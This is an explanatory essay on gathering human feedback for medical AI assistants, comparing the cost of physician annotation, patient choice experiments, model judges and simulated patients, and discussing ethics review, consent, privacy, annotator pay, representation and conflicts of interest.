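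The right questions will differ from place to place. Asking about price is essential for a farmer who pays for his own tablets, but would waste the time of someone whose health service provides them free. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to record the decisions people make, and think they should make, across many clinical situations. According to Harvard Magazine, the project aims to test models in settings including rural India and Chinese and American cities.

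## What does the feedback cost, and can cheaper substitutes replace it?

Developers pay physicians for each item they annotate. Much of the cost of a patient survey, by contrast, comes before anyone responds.

### What each method costs

ClinAlign gives the clearest published account of what clinicians' annotation costs. Lyu and colleagues paid $15,172.80 for 632.2 hours of physicians' time, or about $2.16 for each of their 7,034 examples. At the same rate of $24 an hour, a half-hour item like those of Geng and colleagues would cost $12, and a ClinConsensus case that takes 8 to 16 hours would cost $192 to $384.

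Time is a limit as well as money. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, point out that clinicians have little time to spare and need training to apply a rubric consistently, which makes frequent, rapid evaluations impractical. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports that each physician had to give about 60 minutes without pay, which constrained how far the VALUEPRISM researchers could expand their panel of 25. Paying all 25 physicians $100 each would have cost $2,500. Even an hour per physician gives limited information about an individual. After 50 choices each, only 11 of the 25 had priorities that the researchers could statistically distinguish from giving all four values equal weight.

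In a typical discrete choice experiment (DCE), each person answers 8 to 16 questions, according to ISPOR's *discrete choice experiments*. One recent DCE, *Preference-based scoring algorithm to estimate societal utilities*, surveyed 500 people in the UK. Delays are common, and SurveyEngine, a company that sells help with these surveys, warns in *Project planning for a DCE study* that recruiting patients can take three times as long as planned. Time trade-off studies usually need interviews. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* interviewed 1,200 adults over nine months, and each adult valued ten health states.

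Speed may matter more than price to the people who commission such work. In *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle*, Whichello, Levitan and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people with experience of preference studies what they look for in a method at four stages of a drug's development. Quick delivery was among the important criteria at all four stages, while low cost was among them at only two.

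Guideline panels take the most time. *A patient-centered network approach to multidisciplinary-guideline development* (Den Breejen, Hilbink and colleagues, 2014) reports 4,497 hours of work by 35 participants on five linked Dutch infertility guidelines, or about 900 hours per guideline. The project took 20 months. In the United States, direct costs can reach $200,000 per guideline, according to *When is good, good enough?* (2015). A Delphi panel is cheaper if it skips the evidence review and never meets in person.

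### What $50,000 would buy

Suppose a developer has $50,000 and pays everyone involved, from physicians to survey designers, $100 an hour. At ClinAlign's rate of $24 an hour, the numbers in the first three rows of the table would be about four times as large.

| Method | Published figure used | Further assumptions | What $50,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise votes | 1.2 minutes per choice (VALUEPRISM) | Comparing two answers takes no longer; three physicians vote on each pair | 8,300 pairs |
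| Quick rubrics | 5.4 minutes per example (ClinAlign) | None | 5,600 rubrics |
| Careful rubrics | 30 minutes per item (Geng and colleagues) | None | 1,000 rubrics |
| DCE with patients | 8 to 16 questions per person | $30,000 for interviews, design, piloting and analysis; $40 to recruit and pay each patient; 12 questions each | 500 patients, 6,000 choices |
| Delphi | Two or three rounds | Three rounds; 30 experts rate 60 rules in an hour per round; 40 hours of organising per round | Two panels, 120 rules |
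| Guideline panel | 900 hours per guideline | Members are paid for every hour | Just over half a guideline |

The 8,300 pairs would show which answers physicians prefer, but not how many needless referrals patients would accept to avoid one missed emergency. The DCE would estimate that ratio, and the developer could use it in every answer about whether to go to hospital. The DCE would not show whether any of those answers was correct.

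Other people have already paid for most of the guidelines a developer needs. A new guideline panel looks like very poor value for money, so it makes sense to fund one only for questions that existing guidelines don't cover, such as how soon an assistant should mention surgery.

### Models that grade answers and draft rubrics

The most common way to save physicians' time is to have a language model apply their criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench paper reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That standard is modest, since physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench judgements. ClinAlign's physicians disagreed more often when they compared whole answers. All three chose the same answer for 55.2% of the pairs, so two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average (55.2% plus a third of the remaining 44.8%). A model judge that agreed with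 a physician on 70% of those pairs would be as good as a second physician by this measure, though it could still miss errors that it shares with the model it was grading.

Models do better when the question is narrow. In the VALUEPRISM study, one model read other models' free-text advice and recorded which of two options each answer recommended. It matched a human reviewer on all 50 answers checked. Another model had a task that takes more interpretation, labelling the ethical values discussed in each sentence. Reviewers considered about 86% of its labels justified.

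Scores also depend on which model judges, and even a judge that follows a rubric closely will miss errors that the rubric doesn't mention.

Models can also draft the criteria. In ClinAlign, physicians finalised 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round of revision, but that round included corrections, so the figure doesn't show how many drafts were right as written. The VALUEPRISM physicians were much stricter, rejecting 60 of the 110 dilemmas that a model had written and refined. They edited nearly half of the 50 they kept, changing a median of 42% of the words in those they edited. For 36% of the 50, they also corrected the labels for which values were at stake.

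Dilemmas may be harder to write than rubrics. But VALUEPRISM also had a second physician judge each case without seeing the first physician's verdict, whereas ClinAlign's second physician checked the first one's changes. A reviewer with a few minutes and a plausible draft may approve it because nothing looks wrong, without thinking about what is missing. One inexpensive precaution is to have physicians write a few rubrics from scratch and compare them with the model's drafts.

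Checking a model judge is also cheap. At 1.2 minutes per verdict, a physician could review 400 verdicts in eight hours, for $800. If the judge were wrong 10% of the time, this sample would be large enough to estimate its error rate to within about three percentage points. But if the judge passed a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 verdicts, the sample would have a 67% chance of containing no such mistake. Physicians would need to test for these mistakes separately, using answers with planted errors.

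### Simulated patients

A developer could also ask a language model to answer a survey as if it were a patient. The best evidence for this comes from outside medicine. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to 2,907 Americans and to GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer. The stories varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other features. The researchers had not yet published the human results, so the model could not have memorised them.

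GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this just by picking what most people prefer. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first story in every pair. A model that always picks the first will match a random person 70% of the time, while two random people will match each other only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. They say they can't establish whether the model can reveal the preferences of particular individuals.

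The model also came fairly close on trade-offs, with valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work within 50% of the human ones. That is impressive for economics but could be too rough for triage. If patients would accept 20 needless referrals to avoid one missed emergency, an estimate within 50% could be anywhere from 10 to 30. The assistant's threshold for referring people could then be anywhere from a 3% to a 9% chance of an emergency, when the right threshold is 4.8%.

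Two studies tested whether GPT-4 could predict medical choices from earlier ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave it 28 of a cancer patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right about 70% of the time, but with only five examples its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), the same team used choices between donor kidneys. Accuracy was 75.5% after one earlier choice and 80.0% after five.

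Both studies used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from real patients' DCE responses (using a mixed logit in the kidney study). Simulated choices like these fit the formula more closely than real people's choices do. The summaries of the two studies also don't include how often a simple guess would have been right. If one kidney in a pair would clearly last longer and arrive sooner, GPT-4 could predict the choice without knowing anything about the patient. It reached 75.5% with only one example, so it may have been relying mostly on what patients usually want.

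Simulations are less reliable when developers want to know how people differ. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six political choice experiments with simulated respondents, each given the background of a real participant. The models often reproduced how frequently people chose each feature, and sometimes whether a feature made an option more or less popular. They did poorly on the size of the effects, individual choices and differences between groups, and results varied between models. The researchers deliberately used older or cheaper models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better, but the original experiments were already published, which should have made the task easier.

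*Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in an earlier comparison of LLM answers with a US survey about healthcare decisions. Llama 3 captured differences by race and income more accurately than other models, but it also introduced biases absent from the real answers.

Simulated readers are one possible substitute for asking people whether an answer is clear. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 99 members of the public who read hospital discharge summaries. The models' answers were closer to people's on factual questions, such as whether the summary gave a diagnosis, than on how clear or difficult the summary felt. The models also answered "I don't know" less often than people did. On factual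 questions, all four were slightly closer to people with a college degree than to those without one.

When people rated the clarity and difficulty of one long, difficult summary, 23% of their ratings were below the two most favourable options. The two models that Ma and colleagues tested further on that summary chose only those two options. A developer who relied on the models would have concluded that nobody had trouble with the summary.

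Simulated respondents are still useful for testing a survey before patients see it, for example to find a question whose options don't make sense. But in the $50,000 estimate, replacing all 500 patients would save only $20,000. Design and analysis would still cost $30,000, and the developer would need real patients to check whether the simulation was right.

### Learning from doctors who ignore the advice

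Hospitals already collect feedback that requires no annotators. Their records show when a doctor prescribes a different drug from the one software recommended. Singh and colleagues propose treating each such override as a preference for the doctor's choice over the software's. They cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study.

An override can provide more information than an annotator's vote. If the software suggests 10 mg and the doctor changes it to 5 mg, the doctor has indicated that the drug was right but the dose was too high. The patient's records may later show the outcome too. Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 clinicians managing chronic diseases could produce 500,000 to 750,000 accepted, modified or rejected recommendations in six months.

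The difficulty is working out why the doctor disagreed. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor knows something the software doesn't | The patient has stopped taking her tablets | The information the software receives |
| The doctor disagrees on clinical grounds | The patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
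| The doctor has no time | The doctor will discuss the drug next week | Nothing; leave the override out of training |
| Local rules forbid it | A cardiologist has to approve the drug | The software's record of local rules |
| The doctor lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started anyone on the drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Only the second reason is the kind of preference RLHF needs. The software has to infer from patterns which reason applies. In an invented example, experienced doctors reject a heart failure drug 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. Singh and colleagues would read this as a difference in skill. But their method estimates clinicians' skill partly from how well the reward model predicts their decisions, so a doctor who is right when the model is wrong can look unskilled. Singh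 and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the reward model against patients' outcomes. That requires separating the effect of the doctor's decision from how ill the patient already was, which is hard without a trial.

Payment can also cause an override. Under fee-for-service, where a clinic earns money for each visit, sending the patient to a cardiologist generates more visits, and nobody loses income if treatment starts late. Under a contract that pays for results, the same clinic gains by starting the drug promptly. Singh and colleagues include the contract in the reward, so the best action for the same patient can depend on how the clinic is paid. Including it might help explain doctors' behaviour. A developer could use the contract to filter out financially motivated choices, but shouldn't train the assistant to reproduce them.

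The five reasons also have no separate category for a patient who understood the drug and declined it. Her refusal would probably count as something the doctor knew and the software didn't, although developers should want to record such preferences. A short menu that let the doctor click "patient declined" or "not confident" would make overrides much easier to interpret.

Singh and colleagues also describe a way the framework could fail without anyone noticing. If doctors wrongly reject a recommendation often enough, the software will stop making it, and no further overrides will reveal the mistake. The group has not yet published a test of the framework on data.

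### Asking only the useful questions

Active selection still relies on people's answers but asks them fewer questions. The developer asks about the comparisons whose outcomes are hardest to predict. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a choice gives about the gap between two rewards is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. This product is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 for a 95-to-5 contest, so the even one gives about five times as much information.

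Health economists use a version of active selection called adaptive conjoint analysis, in which software uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. It is one of the 33 methods that Whichello and colleagues compared. There is little direct evidence that active selection saves medical annotators' time. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted choices more accurately when the treatments differed more noticeably, which suggests that a developer could skip some of those questions, but they did not test this.

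A simpler kind of selection is to ask for a third vote only when the first two physicians disagree, because otherwise it can't change the majority. ClinAlign had three physicians vote on every pair, but two physicians agreed about 70% of the time, so the developers could have asked for a third vote on only the other 30%. That would have cut the number of votes from about 21,100 to roughly 16,200 and left every majority unchanged. But they would no longer have known which pairs had a dissenter, so this method is a bad idea if the aim is to study disagreement.

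More ambitious selection has two risks in medicine. A comparison may be hard to predict because the patient's age is missing or because doctors have different values, and more votes will not fix either problem. A model that is confidently wrong about a dose will also never select it for review. Developers should therefore reserve some of the budget for randomly chosen cases.

### Where to save

A cheap substitute is safest when a small amount of real feedback would reveal its errors. A model that checks whether an answer mentions a warning sign meets this condition, because a physician can review a sample of its judgments in a day. A model that drafts rubrics also meets it, if physicians have enough time to reject bad drafts. Simulated patients don't meet it when the developer wants to know how patients differ, because checking the simulation requires surveying enough real patients from each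 group to cost almost as much as the full survey.

For a triage assistant, the developer could therefore spend $42,000 of the $50,000 on a DCE with 300 patients, at the costs assumed earlier, and the other $8,000 on 80 hours of physicians' time. The DCE's margins of error would be about 30% wider than with 500 patients. The physicians could check 400 of a model judge's verdicts in eight hours and spend the other 72 correcting 144 model-drafted rubrics, at half an hour each. They would judge far fewer answers than if the developer had spent everything on votes, but patients' preferences would determine how many needless referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

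## What do developers owe the people whose judgements they collect?

A patient who takes part in a choice experiment about knee surgery and a physician who rates an assistant's answers about it may do similar work, but the patient normally gets the protections of health research. An ethics board reviews the study, she gives informed consent, and the researchers declare their funding and often publish their protocol in advance. The physician has a contract that sets the fee and often requires confidentiality. Someone who clicks "thumbs down" in a chatbot has only accepted the terms of service, probably without reading them.

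### When feedback counts as research

The main US rule is the Common Rule, set out in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). It covers human-subjects research that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own annotation. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them, or uses their identifiable private information.

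Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) explain in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that much annotation falls outside the definition of human subjects research because it doesn't collect information about the annotators. A physician who marks a dose as wrong, for example, provides information about the dose. They argue that a researcher who did the marking herself would not be a subject of her own study, so someone she hires to do it isn't one either. A patient who says how many needless referrals she would accept, however, is providing information about herself.

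Here is how the rule would probably apply to five cases, assuming that it covers the university and the hospital:

| Activity | Does an ethics board need to consider it? |
|---|---|
| A university asks patients how many needless referrals they would accept | Yes, though the board may exempt it from most requirements |
| A university hires physicians to mark doses as right or wrong | Probably not |
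| The same university then studies which physicians are strictest | Yes |
| A hospital uses patients' ratings only to improve its own assistant | No, because it isn't seeking general knowledge |
| A company does any of these with its own money | Usually not |

Boards interpret the rule differently, and some count almost any published work that involves interacting with people as human-subjects research. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), one committee classed tests with users as exempt research and evaluation by experts as not human-subjects research. Researchers can't declare their own work exempt, but many seem not to ask a board. Of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned ethics review or an exemption.

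Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole. If one team collects ratings and releases them without names, and another team uses them to study the raters, neither may need review, although a single team doing both would. They propose requiring review whenever researchers plan to release such data. The purpose of ratings can easily change. OpenAI collected physicians' grades for HealthBench to evaluate models, and Borgohain and Mariathas later used them to study how the physicians differed. That analysis is useful and seems harmless, but a doctor who agrees to grade answers has not necessarily agreed to be studied.

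Feedback from patients using a product therefore doesn't usually count as research in the US. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 12-1* confirms that quality improvement falls outside the definition of research if it isn't designed to produce general knowledge. The FDA has a separate definition, quoted by Marshall University, that covers experiments involving a "test article" and human subjects. So a company could need ethics review to test an assistant on patients if the assistant is regulated as a medical device, even without federal money.

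The EU has no single equivalent of the Common Rule, and member states set many of the requirements for ethics review. But the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data whether or not the work is research, so whether a rating counts as research matters less than in the US. A company needs a legal basis for using the data, typically a contract, consent or a legitimate interest (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*). Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent.

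### Consent and privacy

King and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. By default, all six appeared to train on users' chats, which could include health information. Some kept chats indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, covers healthcare providers and insurers, so companies largely set their own rules for health chats, as a privacy lawyer told Axios in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

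Those rules can be hard to follow. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on Health conversations, while its *Health privacy policy* tells users to choose whether the company may. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still rate answers, but a rating makes the entire conversation available for training. Someone who clicks "thumbs down" on an answer about her knee may also be sharing what she wrote earlier about her drinking.

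Two projects handled consent and ethics review differently. *DIAL* (2025) used conversations from a mental health chatbot whose users had opted in to research when they joined, and an ethics board approved the study. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a non-medical study of a company's chats, relied on the user agreement and had no formal ethics review. The paper acknowledges that accepting blanket terms of service isn't informed consent to research, and that the users included elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure.

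The best argument against asking everyone to opt in is that the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. If people with HIV or an addiction refuse more often, the assistant will learn less about what they need. But this is also a reason for developers to reduce the risk that makes these people refuse.

Removing names doesn't eliminate that risk. A model often assigns a higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text outside that data. Someone who knows part of a patient's story can use this difference to guess whether the patient's conversation was in the data, which is called a membership inference attack. If all the conversations came from an HIV clinic, a correct guess would reveal the patient's diagnosis. A model may also reproduce rare details word for word. Ratings carry the same risks, because developers train a reward model on the patient's question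 as well as the two answers.

Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, tries to limit these risks with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training example can affect the finished model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and *S* any set of possible models. Then:

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + δ

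A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, here 0.00001. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's conversation was in the data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that probability to at most 73% if ε is 1, but to as much as 99.9% if ε is 7. The guarantee at 7 is weak in the worst case. It also covers only a single training example, so a patient who contributed several has less protection.

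To achieve this, Bhujel capped each example's influence on each training step and added random noise to the total. Bhujel applied the method to all three stages of RLHF, starting from a small Llama model. The table shows results on 500 yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research.

| Model | All questions correct | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
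| Before training | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| RLHF without privacy | 63.6% | 82.6% | 52.0% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 1 | 55.2% | 97.1% | 4.6% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 7 | 54.6% | 95.3% | 4.6% |

Privacy protection lowered the score by about nine percentage points, which wiped out the gain from training. The private models answered "yes" to nearly everything, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored about 55%. The drop was much smaller on other measures, such as how closely the models' replies resembled physicians' replies. Three language models acting as judges rated a private model above a non-private one, but the non-private model had learned only by imitation, so its lower rating may reflect the lack of RLHF.

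The experiment showed little practical benefit from the added privacy, because membership inference attacks did barely better than chance even against models trained without privacy protection. The formal guarantee could still matter against better attacks. The study also used no human ratings. Bhujel took real physicians' replies as the preferred answers and had a model write the rejected ones in the role of a non-expert, so the trade-offs of protecting real clinicians' or patients' votes remain unknown.

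### Pay and working conditions

Ethics boards often worry that a large payment will pressure people into joining a study, but in annotation the more common worry is that the pay is too low. Kaushik and colleagues describe an experiment that paid crowdworkers $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage. In one version of the task, workers earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled a model. A worker who wrote five questions in ten minutes would earn $4.50 an hour before any bonus.

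Published figures for physicians' pay are scarce and vary widely. Of the projects described earlier, ClinAlign paid $24 an hour, Geng and colleagues paid about $8 an hour ($4 an item), and VALUEPRISM paid nothing.

Physicians can turn down a poor offer, and some are glad to volunteer for research. That is a reasonable defence of low pay for a one-hour academic survey, but a weaker one for months of work for a company, or for lay annotators with few other options. How a developer pays also affects the data, because paying by the item, unlike paying by the hour, rewards rushing. A physician who earns $4 an item can double her hourly pay by spending 15 minutes on each instead of 30, and the mistakes she misses may end up in the assistant's advice.

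Some of the work is also distressing. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study read messages about suicide and self-harm, and crowdworkers in other projects have had to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. If these people don't count as human subjects, no ethics board has to consider the risk to them. Kaushik and colleagues argue that employment and workplace safety rules should protect them instead. But those rules often protect contractors less than employees, so the contract should let annotators skip upsetting items without losing pay.

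### Representation

OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries averages just over four per country, too few to represent a country's specialties, let alone its rural clinics. It also leaves out the nurses and pharmacists who answer many of the same questions. A patient panel surveyed online will miss people who can't read well, have no internet access or are too ill to take part.

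Yu and colleagues report that OpenAI used a screening test to choose contractors for InstructGPT who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. This sensitivity may help annotators avoid offensive answers, but an annotator who is sensitive to farmers' concerns may still not know how much a farmer pays for a month of tablets.

Developers can reasonably argue that people who check medical facts need expertise and don't have to be representative. Gaps in representation matter more for questions about clarity, cost and trade-offs.

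Including more groups raises the question of how to combine their feedback when it conflicts. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, simulated one approach with 10,000 synthetic cases. Each case had a true outcome, such as whether a patient takes her medication. A small network made one prediction from a community-facing description of the case and another from a physician-facing description, then combined them:

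combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The program learned the weight α from simulated feedback. The community gave feedback on every case, but some of it was randomly wrong. Physicians gave feedback on only a few cases and were biased towards saying patients take their medication. α shifted towards the physicians' feedback as the community's became noisier, and towards the community's as the physicians became more biased. When both were unreliable, α stayed near 0.5.

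That is sensible behaviour, but it didn't produce the most accurate predictions. In the four conditions the researchers checked, accuracy was highest with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, while the learned α often went close to 0 or 1. The program was rewarded for agreeing with the feedback rather than for accuracy.

PiPrO is also a poor model of conflicts over values. Every simulated case had a correct answer, so any disagreement came from error or bias. In a real community, rural patients might reject a drug because they can't afford it, and a program like this could treat their priorities as noise. A single α fixes each group's influence across all questions, although patients have a stronger claim to decide trade-offs than doses. Templin and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback will be more complicated. They warn that relying heavily on a community's feedback could reinforce misinformation,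 and that people could flood an open system with false ratings.

### Conflicts of interest

Many guideline organisations ask panel members to declare financial interests and restrict what members with a conflict may do, for example by barring them from voting on a drug whose maker pays them. A developer may write similar rules into annotators' contracts, but a patient who uses the assistant has no way to find out whether it has.

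Training can amplify a small bias in annotators' votes, even when there are thousands of votes. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and nine annotators in ten choose between them at random. The tenth consults for one manufacturer and always chooses its drug. That drug gets 55% of the votes, but under the assumptions in the earlier calculation on majority preferences, the trained model would recommend it 88% of the time.

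Annotators may reasonably object to having their finances published. The developer could collect declarations of interest privately, keep annotators with conflicts of interest away from the relevant questions and publish totals, such as how many had received money from drug companies. It should also disclose its own interests. OpenAI, for example, has a stake in the HealthBench results regardless of what the participating physicians declare.

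### A label for the values in a model

The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces a paper in *NEJM AI* that proposes labelling clinical AI tools with their values. Isaac Kohane led the work, and Susan Wolf, who chairs a consortium at the university, is a co-author.

*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* summarises the proposal, called Values In the Model. In one example, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A tool shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Both answers are medically defensible, so the man can't tell from the advice whose interests shaped it. In another example, clinicians split 47% to 53% on whether to respect a young woman's refusal of anorexia treatment or feed her by tube, and 14 language models were also divided.

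Part of the label would come from the developer and part from testing the tool on cases where values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would help validate the cases, and their choices would provide a comparison. A label might look like this, with invented entries:

| Entry | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended viewpoint | Developer | Advises patients on behalf of a hospital that charges per procedure |
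| Deliberate training | Developer | Not trained to recommend more or fewer procedures |
| General tendency | Testing | Recommends the more aggressive option in 70% of cases |
| Agreement with groups | Testing | Matches most insurers in 80% of cases and most patients in 55% |

It's less clear who would check the label. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* reports that the symposium behind the proposal found no existing organisation with the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. Developers could run the tests themselves, but they would have an interest in the results. Public test cases are likely to end up in models' training data, so the proposal calls for refreshing them regularly. An independent body could keep some cases secret.

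Measuring values is difficult even for a neutral tester. GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* concludes that labels need separate scores for each field, although one case per field is very little evidence. Labels that name abstract values are even harder to justify. When physicians re-tagged the VALUEPRISM cases in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, they agreed with each other's tags only 59% of the time. Reporting how often a tool makes the same choice as most patients avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide which choice counts as "autonomy".

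A label for the underlying model could also mislead, because a hospital's instructions can change the model's advice. GPT-4, for example, gave different advice about growth hormone when told to write as a doctor than when told to write as an insurer. Testers would need to assess each tool in the form patients or clinicians use, and repeat the tests after major updates. Many patients would probably ignore the label, as they ignore privacy policies. Hospitals choosing between tools are more likely to read it, and could refuse to buy one that sides with insurers much more often than with patients.

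The label could also describe the people who gave the feedback. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, a separate proposal, already covers whether medical experts helped develop a model and what data went into it. A values label could add how many patients took part, how the developer recruited them, what it paid annotators and how many annotators declared a conflict of interest.
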